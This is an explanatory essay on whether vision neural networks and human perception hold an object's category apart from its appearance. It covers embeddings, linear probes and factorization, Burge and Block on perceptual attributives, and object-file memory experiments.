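# Do vision models represent an object's category separately from its appearance?

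## What would it mean for a model to hold category apart from appearance?

A vision model is a neural network that takes a digital image and computes something from it, such as a label, a caption or an outline around each object. Nearly every vision model first turns the image into a long list of numbers, called the embedding, and then computes its answer from that list alone. If a model can name the cat in a photograph, the embedding must therefore contain some information about category, the kind of thing the object is. The embedding generally also contains information about appearance, meaning the object's shape, size, colour, texture, position and orientation, and in video its motion.

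Whether networks represent category separately from appearance is partly a philosophical question. Tyler Burge, a philosopher of perception, claims that perception never attributes a category to something without also attributing low-level properties to it, though he writes about biological visual systems, not software. The question is also practical, because a model that ties "cat" too closely to fur may fail to recognize a porcelain cat. But "separately" has at least five meanings in this question, and an experiment that answers it for one meaning can leave it open for the others.

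### How a network builds an embedding

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, three per pixel (for red, green and blue). In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) report that one widely used model turns such an image into an embedding with 768 numbers at each position in a 14 by 14 grid, which is also 150,528 numbers. At that point the network has redescribed the picture more than compressed it. Many systems compress it later by keeping only one vector of 768 numbers for the whole image.

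The network turns pixels into an embedding through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. Each resulting number is the activation of one unit, or neuron. The weights start random, and training gradually adjusts them to reduce some measure of error, so nobody chooses by hand what a given unit responds to.

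In a convolutional network, each early unit takes its input from a small window of the image, and the network applies the same weights to every window. Units in later layers draw on larger regions. *Understanding Human Object Vision* (Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2022) describes units in the last layers as typically having access to the whole previous layer. AlexNet, the convolutional network that beat all earlier methods on the ImageNet recognition challenge in 2012, had a second-to-last layer of 4,096 numbers, which researchers often used as its embedding.

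The main alternative is the vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). It cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels (196 of them for the image above), turns each patch into a vector and adds a code for the patch's position. It also uses one extra vector, the class token, that doesn't correspond to any patch. In the attention step, every vector takes in a weighted mixture of all the vectors, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves. A small network then processes each vector separately. The base model performs these two steps 12 times. The class token's final vector serves as the embedding of the whole image, and the others serve as embeddings of the patches. Later models are much bigger. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of the same name with 6.7 billion parameters, 40 rounds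 of attention and 4,096 numbers per vector.

Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, found that vision transformers progress from colours to objects across their layers, even though attention reaches across the whole image from the first layer and could in principle allow units for whole animals there. They took four transformers with the same 12-layer design but different training, and labelled each unit with the English word that best fitted the images that activated it most. Colour words dominated the first layer, where 19 units of one model were labelled "green", and had almost gone by the last. Textures and materials were common in the middle layers, and objects and living things towards the end. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, showed much the same order.

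This evidence doesn't show that networks discard appearance from layer to layer. The method gives each unit at most one word, and the researchers kept only the words that fitted better than the layer's average, which left a little over 300 of the 768 units per layer. The count would therefore miss a colour represented weakly across hundreds of units. Allakhverdov and colleagues also trained a second network to reconstruct photographs from last-layer embeddings, and the reconstructions were recognisable and included the colours.

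### What the training rewards

The architecture has little effect on what an embedding keeps, and the training task matters more. The oldest method trains on labeled images. The standard ImageNet set has about 1.3 million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and the network is scored only on whether it picks the right class. Training therefore rewards keeping texture only where it helps identify the category, though it puts little pressure on the network to discard the rest.

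Self-supervised training uses tasks built from the images themselves instead of labels. A masked autoencoder learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture. DINOv3 learns to produce matching outputs for different crops of one photograph and to predict the embeddings of hidden patches. Siméoni and colleagues trained it on 1,689 million images selected from public Instagram posts, along with images from other sources. In a shortened training run, a simple classifier on the embeddings reached 87.2% accuracy on ImageNet's categories, so category information can arise in training that uses no category names.

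The third recipe uses captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image-text pairs to train CLIP, described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. One network embeds the image and another embeds the text in the same space, and training makes true pairs more similar and false pairs less similar. A batch of 32,768 true pairs gives over a billion false ones. Training therefore favors image features that match what people write in captions, which is often the object's category and sometimes also its color or material, as in "white cat" or "porcelain cat". The image network can be convolutional or a transformer, since architecture and training task are separate choices.

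A comparison of two CLIP-like models, SigLIP and SigLIP2, gives some evidence that the training task affects how much information about appearance survives. The models share an architecture, but SigLIP2 was trained on captioning and image-based tasks as well as on matching images with text. Allakhverdov and colleagues could reconstruct photographs more faithfully from SigLIP2's embeddings than from SigLIP's at all four image sizes they tried. The training data also differed somewhat, and the researchers scored faithfulness with embeddings from CLIP and from SigLIP2 itself, so the size of the gap is less certain.

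### A cat or a dog, in fur or in porcelain

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to illustrate the senses of "separate". Suppose a network's only inputs are images of a furry cat, a furry dog, a porcelain cat and a porcelain dog. Here are three ways it might encode them.

| | Perpendicular code | Slanted code | Interacting code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur cat | (1, 1) | (1.6, 0.8) | (1, 1) |
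| Porcelain cat | (1, −1) | (0.4, −0.8) | (−1, −1) |
| Fur dog | (−1, 1) | (−0.4, 0.8) | (−1, 1) |
| Porcelain dog | (−1, −1) | (−1.6, −0.8) | (1, −1) |

In the perpendicular code, the first number gives the category and the second gives the texture, and the four points form a square. The slanted code adds a category part, (1, 0) for cats and (−1, 0) for dogs, to a texture part, (0.6, 0.8) for fur and (−0.6, −0.8) for porcelain, and its points form a leaning parallelogram. The interacting code uses the same square as the perpendicular code but swaps the porcelain cat and the porcelain dog, so what the first number means depends on the second.

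### Five senses of "separate"

In the least demanding sense, a model holds category apart from appearance if one fixed rule gives the right category for both fur and porcelain animals. Researchers usually restrict the rule to a weighted sum with a cut-off, and a classifier of that kind trained on embeddings is called a linear probe. For the perpendicular code, the first number alone is enough. For the slanted code, 0.8 times the first number minus 0.6 times the second gives 0.8 for both cats and −0.8 for both dogs.

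In the interacting code, no weighted sum of the two numbers separates cats from dogs. The point halfway between the two cats is (0, 0), and so is the point halfway between the two dogs. A straight line with both cats on one side and both dogs on the other would need that point to be on both sides. Yet multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog. The code therefore contains the category, but whether the category counts as readable depends on how complex a decoder one allows. The same caution applies to brains. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) points out that sophisticated models can decode object category even from early visual areas.

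Recognition networks do well on the stricter, simple-reader version. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (Cadieu, Hong and colleagues, 2014) used 1,960 images of 49 objects from seven categories, rendered at many positions, sizes and angles, each on a new background. The best networks of the day placed images from the same category close together in their embeddings despite this variation. A model of V1, the first visual area of the cortex, scored close to zero no matter how complex a function the researchers allowed.

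In a second sense, category and appearance are separate if they lie along different directions in the embedding space. This means that changing the category always shifts the embedding along one line, changing the texture always shifts it along another, and neither shift depends on the other property. The lines meet at 90 degrees in the perpendicular code and at about 53 degrees in the slanted code. In the interacting code, changing a cat to a dog shifts the embedding two steps left if the animals are fur and two steps right if they are porcelain, so category has no consistent direction.

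Another question is whether one property can be changed without the other. In both the perpendicular and the slanted code, adding (−2, 0) turns either cat into the dog of the same texture. In the slanted code, however, the weights that read the category, 0.8 and −0.6, point along a different line from this shift. Moving the fur cat along those weights until it reads as a dog raises its second number from 0.8 to 1.76, far beyond the value for fur. In the interacting code, no single shift works, but flipping the sign of the first number exchanges cats and dogs without changing texture.

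Real embeddings can contain operations of this flipping kind. From 1,024 photographs and copies with red and blue exchanged, Allakhverdov and colleagues estimated a single matrix that preserves lengths and returns the original vector when applied twice. They multiplied the embedding of a new photograph by this matrix at every grid position and reconstructed the picture from the result. Its reds and blues were exchanged, a clean edit of one aspect of appearance. Exchanging a category is harder, since cats and dogs also differ in shape.

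In the most radical sense, a model would represent category without appearance. Both cats would get (1, 0) and both dogs (−1, 0), so the code would not show whether an animal was fur or porcelain. Burge's claim rules out this sense for perception. The whole representation must exclude appearance, so the perpendicular code does not qualify. Its second number encodes texture, even though its first does not vary with it.

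The last sense, binding, applies only when an image contains several objects. It means that each category stays attached to the right object's appearance. Suppose a network adds up the embeddings of the objects in view. In the perpendicular code, a fur cat with a porcelain dog gives (1, 1) + (−1, −1) = (0, 0). A porcelain cat with a fur dog also gives (0, 0), so the sum doesn't show which animal was furry. The slanted code fails in the same way. The interacting code, though awkward for a linear probe, distinguishes the two scenes, giving (2, 0) for the first and (−2, 0) for the second. Networks need not add embeddings like this, and one that stores a separate vector for each object avoids the problem.

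So binding is independent of the other senses, and can even conflict with them. Some of the other senses do imply others. If category and appearance have different directions, a weighted sum can read the category, provided no mixture of appearance changes has the same effect as a change of category. A weighted sum can also read the category from a code that contains no appearance, though there is then no appearance direction to measure an angle against. But a successful probe doesn't establish the angle between category and texture, whether texture is still present, or whether the network's later layers use what the probe found. A clean edit can also be possible where a linear probe fails, as the sign flip in the interacting code shows.

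### Discarding appearance or setting it aside

A network that has to name cats in any texture can go about it in two quite different ways. Under invariance, the embedding stays the same when texture changes, so texture is gone. Under factorization, texture still changes the embedding, but along directions that category does not use, ideally perpendicular ones. Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, measure both in terms of variance, the average squared distance from the mean:

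- Invariance to a property is 1 minus the share of the total variance that the property causes.
- Factorization of a property is 1 minus the fraction of its variance that falls within the directions that the other properties use.

For texture, the perpendicular and slanted codes have the same invariance, 0.5, because texture causes half of the total variance in each. Their factorization scores differ. None of the texture variance in the perpendicular code falls along the category direction, so it scores 1. In the slanted code, 0.6² = 0.36 of the texture variance does, so the score is 0.64. The fully invariant code has an invariance of 1 and no texture variance to factorize. A high factorization score does not guarantee that a linear probe will work. The interacting code scores 1 for category because its cat-to-dog shifts run left and right while the average difference between fur and porcelain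 runs up and down. As Lindsey and Issa acknowledge, the formula accounts for which directions a property uses but not for how the values are arranged along them.

Both strategies can support recognition, but the slant makes it less reliable, even where a straight line still divides the classes. In the example, the gap between cats and dogs shrinks from 2 to 1.6, so random noise pushes more animals across the line. Lindsey and Issa simulated this with ten two-valued properties. They tilted the directions of two properties towards each other, added noise, and trained classifiers on a few examples. Accuracy fell as the tilt turned the square into a parallelogram.

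The researchers also tried this on recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. They used a computer to rotate the average responses to the different objects so that the differences between objects overlapped with the variation within each object, while the degree of invariance stayed the same. A decoder then became much worse at telling the 64 objects apart, so invariance alone could not explain its earlier accuracy.

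According to Bracci and Op de Beeck, classic theories of object recognition assumed that useful high-level representations abstract away from low-level features, and early experiments seemed to support this. Since the 2000s, however, studies have found that high-level visual cortex also responds to position and many other low-level properties. The assumption looks even weaker for artificial networks. *Limits to visual representational correspondence between convolutional neural networks and the human brain* reports that the tolerance of object representations to transformations rises from lower to higher areas in the human brain but falls from lower to higher layers in 14 convolutional networks. The paper's tentative explanation is that the networks group all instances of an object under one label by brute force, without necessarily preserving the relations among objects across transformations.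 If so, a network could name every porcelain cat correctly even if no single shift in its representation space led from cats to dogs for both furry and porcelain animals.

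## What does Burge claim about how perception represents categories?

Burge (2014), in *Reply to Block*, argues that a visual system cannot represent something as a face or a body without attributing to it a shape or motion by which it perceives the thing as such. The argument concerns how the visual system arrives at a category, not whether it must store category and appearance together.

### What an attributive is

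Burge claims that a perceptual state has the structure of a noun phrase such as "that F" or "those Fs". One element picks out a particular thing, as pointing does. The other, the attributive, attributes a property, relation or kind to it. Seeing a lemon might involve attributives for yellow, for a rounded shape and perhaps for being a body, all applied to the same thing. Burge treats attributives as psychological capacities rather than words in the head, and he thinks that even very simple animals have some.

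Burge distinguishes perception from the earliest stages of vision on the grounds that perceptual states can be accurate or inaccurate. The eye's first responses to light correlate with features of the environment, and that is their function, but he denies that they can be accurate or inaccurate. Perception involves constancy, the capacity to represent the same property even when stimulation varies widely, as when a plate looks round from several angles.

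Low-level attributives are those for appearance, and all others are higher-level. The dispute is over which higher-level attributives the visual system itself produces. Nobody doubts that vision produces attributives for shapes, or that people can represent an economic recession only through a concept. Burge expects the evidence to show that vision also produces attributives for bodies, faces, some facial expressions, and perhaps danger and food, though he thinks only the case for bodies is close to secure. He sees no evidence of visual attributives for pianos or species of birds. He also doubts that vision could supply an attributive for a natural kind, if having one requires grasping the difference between what a thing looks like and what it is. On his view, then, "cat" in the zoologist's sense may not be a perceptual category.

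### From shape to face

Burge's argument starts from the claim that perceptual systems first attribute low-level properties, such as shape, texture and motion. Normally, every cause of a higher-level attribution acts through these low-level attributions. A thing's being a face can therefore influence the visual system only through properties like its shape, texture or motion, and the system must attribute some of these to attribute facehood.

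The conclusion also applies beyond perception. Burge thinks that, on the basis of vision alone, a person can represent something as a piano, a pine tree or a favourite movie villain only by way of low-level attributions, even when the attributive for the category forms after visual processing. This generality makes the argument hard to deny, but it also limits what the argument can establish. The concept of a piano depends on perceived shape just as a visual attributive for faces does, so the dependence alone can't settle whether a category and a shape belong to the same state.

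The dependence also runs in only one direction. According to Burge, if someone showed you that a pattern you took for a face is not one, you would stop attributing facehood to it but would still attribute the same shape. He concludes that the two attributions operate differently in a person's psychology, so attributing facehood isn't merely attributing a certain shape.

### The banana and the generic shape

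No single shape goes with a category. People recognise faces that are half hidden, disfigured or reduced to a few pencil strokes. Burge accounts for this by distinguishing specific from generic low-level attributives. A specific attributive represents the most specific shape one sees at a given position, such as a tubular quarter-moon of a certain size and curvature that tapers to narrow ends. The visual system may group this shape with many others, larger or smaller and more or less tapered, that are characteristic of one kind of edible body, the banana. An attributive for the whole group is generic, but it still represents shape, even if the shape is not one that geometers would study.

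A generic face-shape groups specific shapes by their effect on the perceiver. It includes every shape that would lead a given person, at a given time, to perceive a face, allowing for mistakes in seeing the shape. The group changes as the person learns or adapts, but Burge insists that it is still objective. He compares it to the North Sea, an example from the logician Gottlob Frege. The North Sea plays no role in physics, but shipping routes and territorial claims depend on it.

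This definition makes the dependence claim difficult to refute. If someone recognises cats in a hundred poses, that is enough to make the shapes in those poses part of one generic cat-shape, so the category still comes with a shape. The fur cat and the porcelain cat from the earlier example share that generic shape too. A brain or a network that responds in the same way to two different-looking cats is therefore not a counterexample to Burge's claim. A counterexample needs two triggers with no relevant shape in common, such as a picture of an apple and the word "apple". The memory experiments on people and the tests on networks that handle words and pictures are both attempts to provide one.

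### The dispute over adaptation

Burge was replying to Ned Block, another philosopher of perception. In *Seeing-As in the Light of Vision Science*, Block asks how anyone could tell a face attributive from the accompanying bundle of low-level attributives. People perceive pictures moderately well at six per second and better than chance at twelve, which is too fast for higher processes to have much influence. So there must be clusters of low-level features that coincide with facehood as far as people can recognise it. Block calls such a cluster "recognitionally coextensive" with the category, and he thinks only experiments can separate the two.

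Block relies mainly on adaptation, the aftereffect of prolonged exposure. People who stare at a waterfall and then look away see still things drift upward. Someone who stares at a fearful face for a minute tends to see an ambiguous face as angry. Block reports that this effect weakens somewhat but persists when the low-level properties change and the expression stays the same. He thinks only a "baroque" collection of low-level properties could explain that.

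Block also draws on an experiment by Susilo, McKone and Edwards with faces and capital Ts. Eyes, nose and mouth form a rough T, so the researchers could stretch both kinds of image in the same way. Participants stared at a face or a T for four seconds and then judged whether a second face or T was longer or shorter. A long first image makes the second look shorter. This aftereffect should be as strong from face to T as from face to face if people perceive faces purely as shapes, and it should not transfer between the two at all if only face-specific attributives produce it. The share of the aftereffect that was specific to faces was 8% for upside-down images and 55% for upright ones. Block concludes that high-level attributives play a slightly larger role than low-level ones in the perception of upright faces. He grants that upright and inverted faces also differ in low-level ways, such as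 which way the eyebrows curve.

Burge agrees that face attributives exist and that they are probably perceptual, but he doesn't think adaptation shows this. A T has only some of the geometry of a face. The 55% might come entirely from shapes that faces have and Ts lack, in which case the experiment separates two kinds of geometry rather than geometry from category. More generally, if adaptation changes the low-level attributions, it will also affect any category attribution that depends on them, even one formed only after perception. He predicts that bird experts would adapt to the shapes that distinguish species, without needing a visual attributive for any species. Adaptation alone therefore can't establish, even provisionally, that the visual system produces a given category attributive.

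Burge has the stronger argument in this exchange, but he shows only that low-level attributives could explain adaptation entirely, not that they do. He also needs facehood for his own explanation, because geometry doesn't explain why the visual system groups exactly these shapes together.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

In his reply, Burge writes that higher-level facial attributives "never float free from low-level geometrical attributions in formation processing". Quilty-Dunn, in *Perceptual Pluralism*, quotes this sentence without its last three words, so a description of how a face attribution comes about reads as a description of the attribution for as long as it lasts.

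The difference between the full sentence and the shortened one determines which evidence counts against Burge's claim. Quilty-Dunn, who holds that perception uses both picture-like and language-like representations, cites experiments in which people appear to remember an object's category separately from its appearance. If a person recognises an apple by its shape and a second later retains only the category "apple", that would refute the shortened sentence but not the full one. The experiments could still be a problem for Burge, because he also holds that perception and short-term perceptual memory have similar formats, but they would then be testing that view rather than the sentence about faces.

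Three claims are in play here:

- **Computation:** the visual system computes category attributions from appearance attributions.
- **Accompaniment:** whenever perception attributes a category, it also attributes some appearance.
- **Shared vehicle:** the same vehicle, meaning the physical or computational state that carries the content, carries both the category and the appearance.

Burge explicitly makes the computation claim. He is also committed to accompaniment, at least when a perception forms, because he holds that the visual system always has a specific geometrical attribution from which to compute a facial expression. In his reply to Block, he gives no argument for a shared vehicle, and he describes low-level and higher-level attributions as two types of states, which fits poorly with the idea that they share one.

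Computing an object's category from its appearance doesn't guarantee that a representation of the appearance accompanies the representation of the category. A visual system could use a shape to work out that something is a face and then discard the shape. People looking at a face evidently keep the shape, since they can point to the chin. This fits another of Burge's theses, that a visual perception is a rich spatial array of attributives at various levels of specificity. That thesis supports accompaniment much better than the order of processing does.

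A representation of a category can accompany a representation of appearance without the same state carrying both, just as a caption can accompany every photograph in a newspaper without being part of the picture. In *Iconicity, 2nd-Order Isomorphism, and Perceptual Categorization*, Gross describes two possibilities. After representing something as cohesive, rigid and bounded, the visual system might enter a distinct state that represents it as an object. Alternatively, the state that represents those low-level features might also represent objecthood, because of its further effects on processes such as tracking and grasping. Gross treats this second possibility as an empirical hypothesis. That seems right, because Burge's argument about formation doesn't settle whether there is one state or two.

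The reverse inference is safe. If every vehicle that carries a category also carries appearance, then no category can occur alone.

### Does picture-like format supply the shared vehicle?

The format of perception might support a shared vehicle even if the order of processing can't. In *Reply to Rescorla and Peacocke*, Burge (2014) compares seeing to drawing. He claims that nobody can visually represent an edge as such without representing its length, shape and orientation, just as nobody can draw a line without drawing those properties. Quilty-Dunn quotes the remark as a statement of the view that perception is iconic, or picture-like.

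But edges, lengths and orientations all belong to appearance. The remark links these low-level properties only to one another, so linking a category to them requires another premise. The comparison with drawing doesn't provide that premise, because a drawn line has a length but nothing in a drawing of a cat belongs to a species.

According to Quilty-Dunn, the parts of an icon correspond to parts of the scene, and each part represents several properties at once. In a photograph of Bob Dylan in a checkered shirt, the part that shows the left side of the collar shows its shape, texture and shade together, whereas the word "checkered" in a sentence about the shirt gives only the pattern. Philosophers call a representation holistic when it combines properties as the photograph does. In Quilty-Dunn's view, an icon can also represent high-level properties, but only in combination with low-level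 ones, as the photograph represents Dylan by showing how he looked when it was taken. The shared-vehicle claim follows from applying this principle to categories.

Burge does not accept a strong version of the shared-vehicle claim, on which nothing in a perceptual state distinguishes how it represents category from how it represents shape. He argues that the colour of a patch in a picture represents colour and the patch's shape represents shape, so different aspects of the picture do the representing even though they occur together. He says the same of perceptual states.

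Burge's later book, *Perception* (2022), is compatible with this reading. In it, he explains how the form of perceptual representation is embedded in an iconic format, focusing particularly on how perceptual categorizations form. Gross reports that Burge uses "categorization" there only for attributing kinds, so attributing a colour doesn't count. A category attribution can be embedded in an iconic format without being pictorial itself, just as a subway map includes station names, which are words, in a picture-like layout.

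Clarke (2021), in *Mapping the Visual Icon*, uses labels to show that a representation can have one of the two characteristics of icons without the other. On a map with labels such as "red here", parts of the map correspond to parts of the scene, but a label leaves open the shape and size of the red region. Clarke also thinks that early vision violates the holism principle. In an experiment by Treisman and Schmidt, people glimpsed three coloured letters for about a fifth of a second without attending to them directly. They regularly reported wrong pairings, such as a blue O when the display contained a blue T and a red O. These errors are puzzling if the same part of the representation carries both colour and shape. If holism fails even for colour and shape, it is weak support for the claim that the same part carries both shape and category.

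Block defends iconic perception in a sense that doesn't require parts. On his definition, as Gross sets it out, relations among the representations mirror relations among the things represented, and degrees of difference in one correspond to degrees of difference in the other. Mercury in a thermometer mirrors temperature in this way. A rate of nerve firing could mirror duration, although a rate of 50 per second doesn't contain a rate of 17 per second as a part. Categories are hard to fit to this definition because it sounds wrong to call one thing "facier" than another. Gross considers a reply that drops the talk of degrees and requires only that categories occupy positions in a structured space. In *Perception is iconic; cognition is discursive*, Block (2023) rejects the view that object perception is language-like and disputes the use of the memory experiments to support it.

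Quilty-Dunn's *Visual Icons* gives a more detailed account, with five signature properties of icons: they represent many items, they represent many features, their composition is spatiotemporal, it is also holistic, and their basic elements are analog. He argues that these properties cluster in the early visual processing of scenes, and he explains this by proposing that icons coordinate several analog dimensions in one space. Some dimensions of a visual icon are mandatory and don't repeat, while others depend on these and are optional and repeatable. In a photograph, for example, each spot has its own location, but the same shade of grey can appear anywhere. It isn't obvious how "cat" could be a dimension like greyness, so this account helps more with colour and location than with category.

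### What the claims predict about networks

Burge's claims are about states that can be accurate or inaccurate. It is an open question whether a network's activations are such states or only correlate with features of images, as the eye's first responses to light do. Testing the claims on networks requires restating them as claims about what information a decoder can recover from an embedding and which parts of the network carry that information. A result about the restated claims is not necessarily a result about perception.

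The computation claim then becomes partly trivial, since a network that receives only pixels must compute the category from them. The substantive version of the claim predicts that the network encodes the object's shape, texture or some other aspect of its appearance as a step towards computing the category, and that damaging this information impairs the category judgement. Dorszewski and colleagues found a progression from colours to objects across the layers, which fits this prediction but doesn't show that the object units depend on the colour units. Burge's point about adaptation also applies here, because damaging shape information could change the network's answer whether or not the network has a code for the category beyond its code for the generic shape.

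Accompaniment predicts that every embedding that reveals an object's category also reveals something about its appearance. The perpendicular and slanted codes pass this test, and a code that assigns (1, 0) to both cats fails it. The colour photographs that Allakhverdov and colleagues reconstructed from last-layer embeddings support accompaniment. But it is hard to know where in the network to apply the test. A classifier may end by printing the word "cat", which carries no information about this cat's appearance, but a defender of accompaniment can say that the printed word belongs to judgement, not perception. A defender can answer any counterexample this way unless researchers decide beforehand which layers to compare with perception.

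The shared-vehicle claim makes no definite prediction about a network until we specify what a vehicle is. Suppose we rotate the perpendicular code by 45 degrees. The fur cat becomes (0, 1.4), the porcelain cat (1.4, 0), the fur dog (−1.4, 0) and the porcelain dog (0, −1.4). Each number now depends on both category and texture, so if the vehicles are single units, category and texture share them. But the sum of the two numbers is 1.4 for both cats and −1.4 for both dogs, and the second number minus the first is 1.4 for both fur animals and −1.4 for both porcelain ones. If the vehicles are directions, category and texture therefore have separate vehicles, as they did before the rotation.

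This kind of mixing doesn't make a vector picture-like. Neither number in the rotated code stands for an ear or a tail, and deleting one doesn't leave a depiction of half a cat. The rotated code is a small example of a distributed code, in which each property is spread over many units and each unit helps code many properties. Like a photograph, it has no separate unit for each property, but its parts don't correspond to places in the scene as a photograph's do.

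The grid of patch vectors in a vision transformer is closer to a picture, but attention mixes the patches, so researchers have to measure how well each vector still corresponds to its own place in the image. Even if the vectors do correspond to places, category and colour may lie along separate directions within each one, which would make the grid more like Clarke's labelled map than a photograph. By Block's definition, a single vector for a whole image could be iconic without having parts that correspond to places, as long as its function is to track graded differences in the scene through graded differences in the vector.

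## Do memory experiments show people holding a category without its appearance?

People recognise something slightly faster when it reappears in the same moving box as before, even if it first appeared as a word and returns as a picture, or first appeared as a picture and returns as a sound. Quilty-Dunn argues from this that the visual system stores an object's category as a separate symbol. Block (2023), in *Let's Get Rid of the Concept of an Object File*, replies that the experiments test working memory, not perception.

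### Two moving boxes

Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs reported the basic effect in 1992, using a method called object reviewing. A participant sees a letter appear briefly in each of two identical boxes on a screen. The empty boxes then move to new places, and a letter appears in one of them. The participant either names this letter or indicates whether it is one of the two shown earlier.

People respond faster to a letter they have just seen in either box than to a new one, which is ordinary priming. They respond faster still if the letter reappears in the box where it first appeared, and this extra gain is called the object-specific preview benefit. If response times were, to invent some numbers, 600 milliseconds for the same box, 620 for the other box and 650 for a new letter, the benefit would be the 20-millisecond difference between the two boxes. The boxes look alike and have moved, so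 neither a box's appearance nor its position on the screen can explain the gain. The task also gives participants no reason to remember which box held which letter.

The usual explanation is that the visual system keeps an object file for each box. Hollingworth and Franconeri (2009) describe a theory in which a position marker stays with an object as it moves, and the object's colour, shape and identity can attach to the marker. If the letter T was in a box earlier, its file already contains something that helps people recognise a T. Researchers can therefore find out what a file contains by changing the stimulus between preview and test and checking whether the benefit remains.

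### From a change of case to a meow

Henderson (1994) found the benefit for letters that changed between upper and lower case, and Gordon and Irwin (1996) found it for whole words, as when "bread" became "BREAD". *The role of physical and conceptual properties in preserving object continuity* (Gordon and Irwin, 2000) reports six experiments with words and line drawings. In four of them, the stimulus changed from a word to a picture, or from a picture to a word, between preview and test. Participants still responded faster when the match appeared in the original frame. Gordon and Irwin suggest that object files encode "postcategorical information", which becomes available only once the viewer has identified the object.

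Jordan, Clark and Mitroff (2010) replaced the second picture with a sound. Participants saw a picture in each of two boxes, such as a telephone in one and a cat in the other. The pictures then disappeared, and the boxes moved to the left and right of the screen. A sound came from one side, and participants indicated whether it matched either picture. They recognised a meow as a match more quickly when it came from the side the cat's box had moved to.

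Burge's view can explain the changes of case, because one generic shape can include both forms of a letter. The change from word to picture is a better test of his view because, as Quilty-Dunn points out, the word "apple" and a picture of an apple don't share even a generic shape. If the word helps someone recognise the picture, it must do so through what they both stand for.

However, the word is a poor example of perceiving a category, because reading "apple" in a box doesn't make anyone perceive an apple there. It therefore isn't a case of seeing something as an apple, and Burge's generic apple-shape doesn't apply to it either. The experiments that begin with a picture avoid this problem, because participants get the category by looking at a depicted apple or cat. A faster response to a meow shows that something in the file helps without any match in appearance, but the file could still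 contain the picture's shape and colour.

Studies of infants come closer to showing that appearance can fade while the category remains. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum cite several in *The Best Game in Town* to defend the hypothesis that much of the mind uses a "language of thought", a format with sentence-like structure. Kibbe and Leslie (2019) hid two objects one after the other. Infants did not notice if the first came back with different surface features, but they did notice if a face had become a ball. Pomiechowska and Gliga (2021) measured the brain responses of infants who could not yet talk. For familiar categories such as bottles, the response increased only when an object changed to a different category, not when one bottle replaced another.

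Silent naming can't explain results from infants who have no words, but memory of a generic shape might. Different bottles have similar shapes, so an infant who had forgotten the details of the first bottle could still have remembered roughly how bottles look. The infant studies therefore suggest that infants forget what a specific object looked like, but they may still remember a generic appearance. The experiments with words and pictures rule out that explanation, but they don't show that participants forgot anything about appearance.

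### The case for a separate symbol

Quilty-Dunn concludes that an object file contains a separate symbol for the category, much as a sentence contains the word "cat". On his account of pictures, a picture-like record of the cat could represent its category only together with how the cat looked. If the file stored only that record, it would be hard to explain why the record helps with a meow, which has no visual appearance. He offers his conclusion as the best explanation, not as a proof.

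A rival explanation is that a picture-like record of a cat might call up the sound of a meow by association, because people have often encountered the two together. Quilty-Dunn objects that associations generally form through repeated exposure, while a single preview produces the benefit. This objection seems weak, because participants learned to associate cats with meows long before the experiment. Only the link between the cat and this particular box is new, and Quilty-Dunn's theory also requires that link to form in a single exposure.

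His other objection is better. If association explained the benefit, seeing "doctor" in a box should help most with "nurse" in the same box. Gordon and Irwin tested this in 1996 by asking participants whether a string of letters was a real word. "Doctor" made people faster at "nurse" in general, but showing both words in the same box gave no extra benefit. A word and a picture of the same thing may be more closely linked than "doctor" and "nurse", but object files evidently don't contain everything a word brings to mind.

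### Remembering colour but not orientation

Other evidence against holistic representation doesn't involve categories. If memory stored an object's colour and orientation together, people should usually remember both or forget both. Fougnie and Alvarez (2011) found that people could remember a triangle's colour without its orientation, and vice versa, even when they had more time to study the triangles. Wang and colleagues (2017) showed people coloured triangles at various angles and asked them to detect changes after a delay. Using more colours made colour changes much harder to detect but had little effect on how well people detected orientation changes. The reverse was true for using more orientations.

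Brady and colleagues (2013) found similar results with everyday objects. People remember or forget whether a book was open independently of its colour. They also sometimes remember a feature correctly but assign it to the wrong object. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues take these swaps as evidence of role-filler independence, meaning that the parts of a representation stay the same whatever roles they play. "John" is the same word in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", although his role changes. Similarly, the memory of red seems to be the same whether people assign it to the right object or the wrong one. People can also keep tracking an object after its colour changes or after they have forgotten the colour. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues conclude that an object file resembles a sentence, with a marker as its subject and features as its predicates.

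In *Probing the language of perception*, Caulfield, Halberda and Green (2026) looked for another sentence-like distinction, between the feature that picks out an object and the features attributed to it. Participants found an object that stood out from its neighbours and then recalled its features. Surprisingly, they recalled the feature that made it stand out less precisely than the other feature. The researchers suggest that the first feature directs attention to the object, while working memory prioritises the second. In another task, participants who saw a red tilted bar among green tilted bars preferred "That red bar is tilted" to "That tilted bar is red". This preference is weaker evidence about vision, because speakers have good reason to identify a bar by its distinguishing colour whatever format perception uses.

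Together, the losses and swaps are strong evidence that memory does not store all of an object's features in one indivisible part. They are weaker evidence that it stores them as separate symbols, because a perpendicular code like the one for cats and dogs could also produce independent forgetting. If a vector represents colour and orientation along different directions, noise could blur one without affecting the other.

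### Perception or working memory?

Block accepts that the object files of working memory are partly language-like, but he denies that they show how perception represents objects. In the experiments with pictures and sounds, the boxes stayed empty for about a second, which is longer than the few hundred milliseconds that brief visual memory lasts after a flashed display. Another study found the benefit after eight seconds. A second visual store lasts up to four or five seconds, but new stimuli easily overwrite it, and Block knows of no demonstration of it with moving displays. He adds that participants see empty boxes during the delay, not the apple or the cat.

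Block thinks that matching a bark to a picture of a dog may require inference. Jordan and colleagues made participants remember four digits during each trial to make it harder to encode the pictures in words, but this would not prevent a nonverbal inference. Working memory can also transform what it receives. Kwak and Curtis (2022) scanned people's brains while they remembered either the orientation of a grating or the direction in which a cloud of dots moved. In both cases, brain activity during the delay corresponded to a stripe at the remembered angle, although the dots had contained no stripe.

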